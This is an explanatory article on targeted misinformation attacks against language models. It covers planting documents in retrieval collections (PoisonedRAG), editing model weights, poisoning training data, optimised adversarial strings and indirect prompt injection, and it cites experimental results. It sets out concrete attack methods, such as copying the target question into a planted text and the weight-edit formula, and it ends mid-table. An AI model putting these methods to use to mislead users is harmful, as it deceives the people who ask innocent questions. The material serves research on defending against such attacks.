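# Targeted misinformation attacks on language models, and the risk to systems that retrieve documents and use tools

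## What a targeted misinformation attack is

A targeted misinformation attack is an attempt to make a language model give one particular wrong answer to one particular question. The attacker chooses in advance both the *target question*, which other people will later ask the model, and the *target answer*, the falsehood they should get back. Misinformation in general need not involve such a plan; *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as false or misleading information regardless of intent. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) used the name for edits to a model's internal numbers, but attackers can pursue the same goal in other ways, several of which do not change the model.

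*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one such route with a question-answering system that is asked who the CEO of OpenAI is. The system searches a large collection of texts from Wikipedia for ones related to the question, then gives them to a language model and asks it to answer from them. Normally the search finds a text that names Sam Altman as CEO since 2019, and the model correctly answers "Sam Altman".

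The attacker wants the answer to be "Tim Cook", who ran Apple for 15 years until John Ternus took over in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). The attacker writes a short text saying that Cook has moved to OpenAI as CEO, and gets it into the collection, for example by editing a Wikipedia page before the operator copies it. When a user asks the question, the search ranks the planted text above the genuine one about Altman, which is still in the collection, and the model answers "Tim Cook" based on the planted text. The attack requires no change to the model and nothing unusual from the user.

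This example is hypothetical, but Zou and colleagues have tested the design. When they planted five texts for each of 100 target questions in a collection of 2,681,468 texts, PaLM 2 (a Google model from 2023) gave the target answer 97% of the time.

### How the system arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text it has received so far, its *context*, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

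p(answer | question, context) = p(token 1 | question, context) × p(token 2 | question, context, token 1) × …

This calculation does not check whether the answer is true. The probabilities depend only on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and the text in the context. To get a different answer, an attacker has to change one or the other.

The attack in the OpenAI case works through the model's context. The system it targets uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means it fetches documents related to a question and a language model answers from them. A component called the *retriever* finds these documents by turning the question and every document into *embedding vectors*, lists of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then scores each document's similarity to the question, often using the dot product of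 the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and returns the k documents with the highest scores, the *top k*. Zou and colleagues used k = 5 by default.

The attacker is competing for a place among the k highest-scoring texts, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Each vector here has two numbers, where real ones have hundreds. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). The text about Altman, at (0.7, 0.6), scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.92. A text about Cook's years at Apple, at (0.8, 0.1), scores 0.70. A planted text at (0.8, 0.65) scores highest, at 1.03. If k is 1, the model gets only the planted text. If k is 2, it also gets the text about Altman, and the answer depends on which of the two influences the model more.

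A planted document thus has to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues derive from the structure of the system. The *retrieval condition* is that the document reaches the top k for the target question, and the *generation condition* is that it leads the model to the target answer once it is in the context. A document that only repeated the question would probably reach the top k without changing the answer. The retriever would never fetch a persuasive lie worded very differently from the question. In *knowledge poisoning*, an attacker adds false documents designed to meet both conditions to the collection and leaves the model unchanged.

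Some developers give a language model a list of functions, such as "search the web" or "send a payment". The model can then write a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text with the name of a function and the values to use. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context, where it influences the next token like any other text. A model connected to software in this way is a *tool-using system*, or agent. If the model contains false information about who should receive a payment, the agent can send money to the wrong recipient.

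### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An *untargeted* attack aims at any wrong answer. The difference from a targeted one is easiest to state with the quantity −log p, the *loss*, which is near zero when the model gives an answer a probability near 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true answer:

increase −log p(true answer | question, context)

A targeted attack lowers the loss on the answer that the attacker has picked:

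decrease −log p(target answer | question, context)

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 and the attacker's target answer 0.05. The attacker fills the context with confusing material, and the true answer's probability drops to 0.1, raising its loss from 0.36 to 2.30. This works well as an untargeted attack, but it may fail as a targeted one, because the lost probability may have spread over dozens of other wrong answers, with perhaps 0.1 on the target. A successful targeted attack, however, also suppresses the true answer. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so raising the target answer to 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the true one. Han and colleagues pursued the targeted objective directly by changing the model's weights. Over 1,025 biomedical facts, the average probability of the false completion rose while that of the correct one fell.

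An attacker who cannot see the model's probabilities has to judge an attack by the model's answers. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of target questions on which the system gives the target answer. Suppose that on 100 target questions, attack A causes 60 wrong answers, 4 of them the target answers, and attack B causes 30, all of them the target answers. A causes twice as many wrong answers, but its attack success rate is 4%, compared with 30% for B.

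Attack B is better for a fraudster. Someone who wants customers to call a false support number gains nothing when the system gives them a different false number, and a company that wants its own drug recommended gains nothing when the system wrongly recommends a rival's. A propagandist needs many people to hear the same story. Zou and colleagues mention a false report that a company faces bankruptcy, which could help an attacker only if the system named the intended company. Attack B is also likely to last longer, because a system that fails on 60 questions out of 100 is likely to draw complaints and be repaired. Attack A would suit a saboteur who wants people to stop trusting the system.

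Real attacks fall between A and B, and some come close to B. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence of fabricated clinical evidence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. They then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly without the sentence, 6,735 of them for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With the sentence in place GPT-5.4 got 19.3% of these wrong and chose the attacker's option on 16.6%, so about six in seven of its new errors were the intended one. (They call the larger figure the attack success rate and the smaller one the *targeted* attack success rate. Other papers, including that of Zou and colleagues, use the plain term for the targeted count, and a reader who compares figures has to check which is meant.)

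Some replies are not clearly right, wrong or on target. A system may mention the target answer, Tim Cook, only to reject it, so Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, had a separate model judge whether an answer endorsed the target or only mentioned it. A system may also decline to answer or to act, which is called *abstention*. Abstention defeats a targeted attack on that question, but the user still doesn't get the true answer.

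### Where an attacker's text can enter

The places differ mostly in what the attacker must already be able to do.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the model learns | A way to publish text that the developer will collect, or to contribute to a later training set |
| Model weights | The model's stored numbers | A copy of the model, and a way to get the altered copy into use |
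| Prompt | The text that accompanies the question | A place in the conversation, as its user or through the application that assembles the prompt |
| Document collection | The texts that a retriever searches | Permission to add or edit documents, or an insider who has it |
| Live web | Pages that the system finds at the moment of the question | A website or an account on one, and a high enough place in the search results |
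| Tool results | Emails, database records and other material that a tool returns | The ability to send or write something to the source that the tool reads |
| Stored memory | Notes and past cases that an agent keeps for later | Write access to the store, or interactions and feedback that the agent will save |

Attacks on training data and on weights change the model itself, so the false answer carries over to any system that uses the model. *Training-data poisoning* means adding false or manipulated text to the data on which developers train a model. For *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, on false capital cities. When asked for one factual sentence, each model stated the false capital on 11 of 12 items, while versions trained on true statements never did. The test was tiny, and when asked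 for only the city name, the Llama model gave the false one just once.

Attacking through the weights takes more skill but requires no influence over anyone's data. Han and colleagues describe a way hospitals might obtain models, in which a group downloads an open model from a shared repository, trains it further for its own use and uploads the result for others. Anyone who can upload an altered copy under a trustworthy name has the access needed for this attack.

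An attacker needs much less to tamper with the document collection. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. A company's private collection is harder to reach from outside, though an employee may have everything needed to alter it. How little an attacker needs may partly explain why many researchers have studied this kind of attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks against retrieval-augmented systems by the point at which the attacker first acts, and 42 of them involved poisoning the stored knowledge before any retrieval.

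Permission to write is separate from knowledge of how the system works. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker has access to the internals of the component under attack, and *black-box* otherwise. The labels apply to one component at a time. For example, Zou and colleagues' white-box attacker can inspect the retriever but cannot see or query the language model. Many operators use retrievers that anyone can download, which makes it more realistic to assume that an attacker can inspect the retriever.

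Tool results and memory matter mainly for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other software as places where an outsider can leave text without access to the channel between user and agent. An agent may also consult a record planted in its memory long after the session in which it arrived. The effects can be small. In the experiments of *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), five planted examples that favoured option C on multiple-choice questions raised the rate of choosing C by at most 1.02 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 1.82 for GPT-4o Mini. False feedback on the agent's answers had a larger effect on both models.

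### False claims and injected instructions

The planted text in the OpenAI case is a false claim about the world. It works because the model treats its context as evidence. Saying that the model "believes" the claim means only that it answers as it would if the claim were true. The attacker could instead have planted an instruction telling the model to reply "Tim Cook" whenever it is asked who runs OpenAI. A model can follow that instruction without any evidence that he does.

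*Indirect prompt injection* is the placing of instructions in a document, web page or tool result so that a model will obey them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content gaining influence over a system that their source has no legitimate authority to direct. It involves a user with an honest task, an agent that works for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. In a *direct* injection, the user is the adversary and types the instructions in. The indirect form is more troubling for agents because one attacker can plant instructions in many pages at once and, as *AgentSys* (2026) points out, an honest user can trigger the attack just by asking the agent to fetch something.

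This distinction determines which defences might work. A system that perfectly separated data from instructions would ignore the planted order, but it would still answer "Tim Cook" after retrieving the false biography, because its operator built it to use documents as data. Instructions are also easier to spot than false claims. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms, whereas a false claim about a chief executive looks much like a true one.

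A false claim can lead an agent to take a harmful action even when the attacker gives no instruction. In the training exercises in *Beyond Belief* (2026), a model sees a message, and a user then makes a request based on it. The model can submit a form, send a payment, share a message, schedule an event or do nothing. In the 249 exercises built on generated misinformation, doing nothing is always the right response. The user, who is entitled to ask the model to act, makes the request, and the attacker supplies only the false premise.

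Some texts fall between a claim and an instruction. Besides fabricated evidence, Linzmayer and Elhadad tested a bare assertion of which option was correct, with no medical content. This is a claim in form, but it gives no reason to accept it and arguably works more like a command. It moved GPT-5.4 to the attacker's option on 43.5% of the questions, compared with 16.6% for the fabricated evidence. A single planted document can also contain both a claim and an instruction.

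### Jailbreaks and ordinary errors

*Jailbreaking* means getting past a model's safety training so that it produces something it would otherwise refuse, such as advice on robbing a bank, an example from Zou and colleagues. The person who writes a jailbreak usually wants the reply, which may do harm because it is accurate. In a targeted misinformation attack, the victim is the person who asks an innocent question. Some techniques work for both kinds of attack. When Han and colleagues applied their weight edits to Meta's Llama-3, the success rate on a jailbreak benchmark rose from 2% to 58%.

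Models also give false answers when no one is attacking them. They invent facts and repeat falsehoods that were common in their training data. *Generative AI and health misinformation* distinguishes both from intentional manipulation. A single wrong answer is not enough to tell which of these caused it. Before any attack, the PaLM 2 system that Zou and colleagues tested answered only 70% of the target questions correctly using the collection of 2,681,468 texts.

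A targeted misinformation attack pushes a model toward a particular wrong answer. Experiments can measure this effect by asking the same questions with and without the planted text. Linzmayer and Elhadad did so for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, using 444 questions it had answered correctly once. When they asked the questions again with nothing added, 20.5% of the answers were wrong because the software samples tokens at random, but only 5.2% of all answers matched the attacker's target. With the fabricated evidence in the context, 73.9% were wrong and 69.4% matched the target.

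## Attacks that need no planted document: poisoned training data, edited weights and optimised prompts

An attacker who cannot plant a document can still control an answer, because the answer's probability also depends on the model's weights and the rest of the context. Someone with a copy of the model can edit the weights directly. It is also possible to publish false text and wait for a developer to train on it, which doesn't require a copy. An attacker who can add to the prompt can append a string of tokens computed to make the target answer likely.

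### Editing the weights

The medical attack by Han and colleagues changed just 1.1% of a model's weights. A change this small can replace a fact because of how language models seem to store facts. Each layer of a model contains a small network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with two matrices. The first, W₁, turns the incoming numbers h into a *key*, k = σ(W₁h), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second, W₂, turns the key into a *value*, v = W₂k. Han and colleagues build on earlier research that treats these key-value pairs as the model's learned associations. When the text is about insulin, the key is a pattern of numbers that stands for insulin, and the value makes "hyperglycemia" a likely answer when the model is asked what insulin treats.

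The attacker wants the same key to produce a different value, one that leads to "hypoglycemia". To find it, the attacker adds a small vector to v and adjusts it step by step, each time in the direction that most raises the probability of the false completion. This gives a new value, v_adv. The attacker then changes W₂ so that the insulin key produces it:

W₂(new) = W₂ + (v_adv − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

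C is the covariance matrix of the keys, which describes how they vary together. Multiplying both sides by k cancels the fraction, so the output for insulin is exactly v_adv. For any other key k′, the output changes by the vector (v_adv − W₂k) times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). This change is close to zero if k′ has little in common with k.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose W₂ has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the key for insulin is (1, 0), so its value is (2, 0). The attacker wants to change that value to (0, 2). With the identity matrix as C, the formula changes the rows to (0, 1) and (2, 3), and the insulin key now gives (0, 2). An unrelated key, (0, 1), gives (1, 3) both before and after the edit. But a key that overlaps with insulin's, (0.6, 0.8), gives (2.0, 2.4) before the edit and (0.8, 3.6) after it.

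Han and colleagues tried this on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the 1,025 test facts, with rephrased versions and questions that approached each fact from another side. A doctor who inspected 50 of the entries found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood. The false completion also became more likely under the rephrased prompts. After an edit about the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside, GPT-J described it as a treatment for hyperglycemia in several different contexts. (Their "success rate" is the share of *tokens* that match the target, so it isn't comparable with the share of questions that other studies report.)

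Ordinary performance seemed intact, as Han and colleagues found no change after the attack in *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. But a few altered facts can easily go unnoticed in an average over a lot of text, and the attack had some side effects. After an edit that made the model describe aspirin as a cancer treatment, its text mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. In a further test, a Llama-3 model edited with false statements gave different answers from the original on 36.0% of questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam. That figure counts any changed answer, whether or not the new one was the attacker's.

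These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then, and they cover only what the model writes. Researchers have since tested whether a false fact also affects a model's decisions, but for facts learned in training rather than direct edits.

### Poisoning the training data

During training, software computes the model's loss on each next token in a passage and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A passage that names Berlin as the capital of France therefore makes "Berlin" a little more likely after similar words. A campaign that repeats this claim pushes the weights in the same direction each time, whereas random errors push them in many directions. The attacker cannot choose which weights change. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) suggests that training may amplify such a repeated association, and compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's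 tendency to find a claim more credible after hearing it several times.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether such an effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. In their *belief manipulation* attack, the poison was imitation chats in which a user compares two things and the assistant always favours the attacker's choice. Half of the 100 comparisons were about products, and half were about facts, where the attacker's choice was the wrong answer.

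The bias was still measurable after the model had been trained on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave invented areas for both. The test was lenient, though, because a model passed whenever it gave the target response a higher probability than the alternative, even if the probabilities were only 2% and 1%.

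In medicine, much less poisoned data can do harm. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false, AI-written medical articles. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. The team also showed how an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's invisible code, where a program that collects training data might still pick it up. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, also concludes that very little misinformation can do harm.

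To assess harm, the team had clinicians review generated passages without knowing which model had produced them. This measures how often a model gives dangerous advice on a subject, which is a broader outcome than giving a wrong answer the attacker chose for a specific question. Popular open-source medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, seems to show that the attack is even easier. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean data, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The attack worked at every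 size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Zhang and colleagues' share of 0.1% would have required 260 million tokens.

But Souly and colleagues did not make a model tell an ordinary user something false. In the main experiment, each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, and the poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger. In smaller experiments, they made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, again only after a trigger.

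The figure of 250 documents probably doesn't carry over to false claims about well-known subjects. The backdoor's trigger is a phrase that hardly occurs in clean text, so the rest of the data doesn't contradict what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. A false claim about a well-known subject would be contradicted by many true sentences in the training data. Souly and colleagues don't settle whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic chatbot training. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

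Later training may also remove more of the poison from larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public comment sections as a way to get poison into training data. The researchers trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. If the trend holds at the size of commercial models, it would count against the idea that scale helps the attacker, but commercial models are so much larger than those tested that this extrapolation is very uncertain.

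### From a false answer to a false decision

All these studies judge the attack by the text a model produces or assigns high probability. Tian and Rizoiu, in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked what happens when something else depends on the model's answer. They trained pairs of models on corpora that matched row by row, except that one gave the true capitals of certain countries and the other gave false ones. Further training can damage a model even when every sentence is true, so they used the model trained on true capitals to measure how much of the change came from further training itself. In some experiments, they also trained a second model on true capitals with a different random seed, to measure how much two models differ without false data.

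They then had each model play a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model never sees the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The true and false capitals call for different answers on four of the seven questions. The rule picks the false capital only if the model's answers fit it on at least three of those four, or on two with a favourable tie-break. The training data contained nothing about the game.

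The table shows the averages over five training runs, with 1,000 added statements per country. The direct test compares the probabilities of the true and false capitals.

| Model | False capital more probable when asked directly | False card chosen, truthful → false training | Correct card chosen, truthful → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
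| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Answers to a direct question would suggest that the attack had succeeded almost completely, but most decisions did not follow the false fact. The error-correcting rule explains only part of this gap. On a single question that distinguished between the two capitals, the poisoned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered in line with the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for its truthful counterparts. The attack also caused errors that the attacker had not chosen. Gemma lost 26.4 points of accuracy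 but picked the false card only 10.3 points more often, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

The opposite failure matters more for anyone who audits a model. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). An auditor checking those probabilities would think these facts were intact, yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model switched from the correct card to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between two truthful models, such switches occurred on an average of only 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

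The size of the shift in probabilities explains how this can happen. In the smaller model, the log-probability of the false capital was 18.4 units per token below that of the true one before poisoning, and 0.15 below afterwards. If these were the only two options, the chance of the false capital would have risen from about one in 100 million to 46%. The true capital was still more probable, so a test that checks only which one ranks higher would miss the change.

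The wording of a request can also affect whether the falsehood appears. One poisoned model answered "the Chilean peso" when asked for the currency used in Chile's capital. When the prompt told it to name the capital first, it answered "Berlin" and then "the euro". Only four prompts met the conditions for this comparison, all from the same model, so the example shows that the effect exists but is little evidence of how common it is.

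General benchmarks are poor at detecting these attacks. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen3.5-9B that the spleen is on the wrong side of the body. The model switched to the false answer on all 12 targeted questions, yet scored only 0.2 points below its truthful counterpart on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Only six of those questions mention the spleen. Two of the six ask where it is, and the poisoned model answered both correctly. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models may have escaped detection for a similar reason.

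The doses in the capital experiments were far larger than an outside attacker could hope to plant. In runs with the two smallest Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens at the higher dose. A second study used real misinformation, at a smaller share of 1.76%. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

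Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on either the posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text. (The model is listed as Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, without mentioning the claim. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The three training runs on the original posts varied considerably, producing 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12.

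Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and others gave 13 or 133 arrests. A check that searched answers for the false number would therefore have missed more than half of the false accounts. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct count of 24. Passages that gave 183 but referred to charges never produced it.

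With further training, the model gave the exact false number less often, but decisions based on its answers did not improve. Between an early and a late checkpoint, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. But when the researchers compared each reported count with thresholds of 50 and 100, which the true count doesn't reach, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of these errors come from ordinary drift, because neutral training also ended with 68 wrong results. Training on the corrected posts ended with 48 wrong results.

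### Optimised prompts

A prompt attack can use the same objective as a weight edit while leaving the weights fixed. The attacker appends a string s to the question and searches for the tokens that minimise

−log p(target answer | question, s)

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Trying every replacement isn't practical either, because a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow two million single-token substitutions at each step.

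Han and colleagues describe a 2023 solution by Andy Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson (a different Zou from the one behind *PoisonedRAG*). The search uses the model's gradients to estimate how a small change at each position in the string would affect the loss. It uses these estimates to pick a short list of promising replacements, computes the actual loss for a sample of them, and puts the best one into the string. After many rounds, the result often looks like gibberish to a person. The method was originally for jailbreaking, with an agreeable opening phrase as the target, but the same mathematics works when the target is a false answer.

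Such a string exploits details of one set of weights. Another model may split the same characters into different tokens and represent them by different numbers, and its later training may have differed, so a string that minimises one model's loss may be far from minimising another's. Even an update to the same model can break it. Some strings do transfer, especially if the attacker optimises against several models at once, and the 2023 paper calls its attacks "transferable", but Han and colleagues describe jailbreaks as brittle in practice. These strings have done poorly against retrieval systems, partly because optimising a string only for the answer does not make the retriever more likely to fetch it.

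An attacker who controls an application's prompt may not need to search for an optimised prompt, because a plain instruction can tell the model what to answer. Reddit users have written prompts by hand that get past commercial safeguards, according to *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes simple attacks that made models recommend ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models could also give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, which makes the errors harder for non-experts to notice.

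### Access, cost, persistence and removal

| | Edited weights | Poisoned training data | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the model and a way to get the altered version into use | A way to publish text that developers collect | A place in the prompt, and usually the weights of the same or a similar model |
| Main cost | A short computation for each fact, then distribution | Writing and placing many documents, then waiting for a training run | A search for each target, repeated when the model changes |
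| Persistence | As long as people use that copy | The life of the model, and of later ones trained on the same text | Only while the string is in the context |
| Removal | Replace the copy with a verified original | Filter the data and retrain, or train on corrections | Delete the string |

To detect edited weights, Han and colleagues propose using a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the weights that changes if any of them do. A hospital can compare the hash of its copy with the one the original developer published. This works well for an unmodified model but badly in the setting they worry about, where groups fine-tune models and share the results, because honest fine-tuning also changes the hash. They therefore also suggest keeping a permanent record of every update and requiring a model to pass medical tests before anyone accepts it. Neither measure has been tested much in practice.

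Poisoned training is harder to undo, and further training that doesn't correct the false facts doesn't help much. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B models on true geography that left out the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals restored the direct answers. In models where false statements had replaced the true ones, the true capital was ahead in at least 96.4% of comparisons after this correction.

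Yet those corrected models picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while truthful models that received the same correction reached 88.4%. The false belief had mostly gone, since the corrected models chose the false capital on 25 of 825 boards, but they had lost the ability to use the facts at all. This severe result comes from one small model and one type of fact. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, and in a similar test with Llama the truthful models deteriorated too.

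Putting the right information in the prompt had a more immediate effect. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, the bushfire models no longer asserted arrests for arson in any of the 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

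## How a planted document is retrieved and changes the answer

An attacker who can add documents to a collection doesn't need the model's weights or have to wait for a developer to train on the documents. Researchers who propose new attacks of this kind usually compare them with PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released as a preprint in February 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. PoisonedRAG assumes an attacker who can add texts to the collection but cannot read those already in it.

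### From the objective to the two conditions

The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a target answer R for each. If D is the original collection and Γ is the set of planted texts, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top k texts for Qᵢ from D ∪ Γ) = Rᵢ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. This is simply the attack success rate. The attacker can't compute it without D and the language model. Even someone who had both would find it hard to maximise, because each question contributes either 0 or 1 and a small change of wording usually has no effect on the total.

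Zou and colleagues replace this objective with the retrieval and generation conditions, which an attacker can work on for one planted text P at a time. The retrieval condition comes from the top-k step in the formula. The generation condition simplifies the rest of the formula by requiring the model to give the target answer when P is the *only* text in its context.

LLM(Q, {P}) = R

The simplification is useful because the attacker can test it on any available model, without access to the collection. Zou and colleagues argue that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others. They call both conditions necessary, which is slightly too strong for the condition that a text must work alone, since two texts could each supply half of a false story and succeed only together. Meeting both conditions isn't sufficient either, because the model may still base its answer on genuine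 texts in the context.

### Writing the text in two parts

A planted text must be retrieved and then change the answer. Text written to do one may fail to do the other, so PoisonedRAG builds each planted text from two parts, P = S + I, where S gets the text retrieved and I contains the false claim.

The attacker creates I first. GPT-4 is given the target question and the target answer, and writes about 30 words supporting that answer. The attacker then gives those words to a model as its only context and asks the question. If the model doesn't give the target answer, GPT-4 writes a new version, up to 50 times. On average this took between 1.2 and 2.7 queries per text, depending on the dataset. When a weaker model, Llama-2-7B, wrote the claims using two worked examples, the black-box attack still succeeded on 79–92% of questions in two of the three datasets and 96% in the third.

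In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is the target question copied word for word. Almost any retriever will give a text that opens with the question a high similarity score, and copying the question requires no computation.

The white-box attacker has the retriever's two encoders, f_Q for questions and f_T for texts, and searches for the S that maximises

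Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S + I) )

The search starts from the question and uses gradients to swap tokens, much as in an optimised prompt, but aims for a high similarity score. It took about 26 seconds per text and produced a string of disconnected words followed by a fluent false claim. A slower method that only swaps in synonyms produced more natural text.

Access to the retriever made surprisingly little difference. On the Natural Questions dataset, the white-box texts filled all of the top five search results and the black-box texts filled 96% of them, but both versions succeeded 97% of the time with PaLM 2. On the HotpotQA dataset, the black-box version succeeded more often, 99% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box token swaps slightly damage the meaning, and that an intact question, which the model reads directly before its answer, also helps with generation.

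### The experiments

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer for each question. Each dataset had its own collection of texts. Natural Questions had the 2.7 million Wikipedia texts mentioned earlier. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, had 5,233,329 texts, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO had 8,841,823 from web pages. The researchers planted five texts per question, and Contriever, a retriever from 2022, returned the top five texts.

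With PaLM 2, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% of the HotpotQA targets and 91% of the MS-MARCO targets. Success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight language models tested, which all date from 2023 and include GPT-4 and versions of Llama-2.

The size of the collection hardly mattered. The same attack succeeded 94–100% of the time in a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia divided into 21,015,324 texts. This is to be expected, since a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the same question, and adding millions of texts on other subjects does not change the top of the ranking.

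The automatic scoring was slightly generous because it counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When the researchers read the replies, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4, though it rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues traced some of the false successes to planted texts that GPT-4 had written as if set in an "alternate universe". Asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, a system using GPT-4 replied that John Williams did in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber did in ours. The scoring software counted this as a success because the reply contained "John Williams".

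Some attacks failed because the planted text mentioned the correct answer. One such text described an imaginary world in which the acetate ion was called the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, acetate. Attacks also failed when the retriever ranked a genuine text in the top five alongside the planted ones.

### What each half does alone

Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with simpler attacks, again with five planted texts per question. The table gives the results for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions. The system also retrieved five texts per question, so one number is enough to measure retrieval, the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

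| Planted text | Share of top-five places | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
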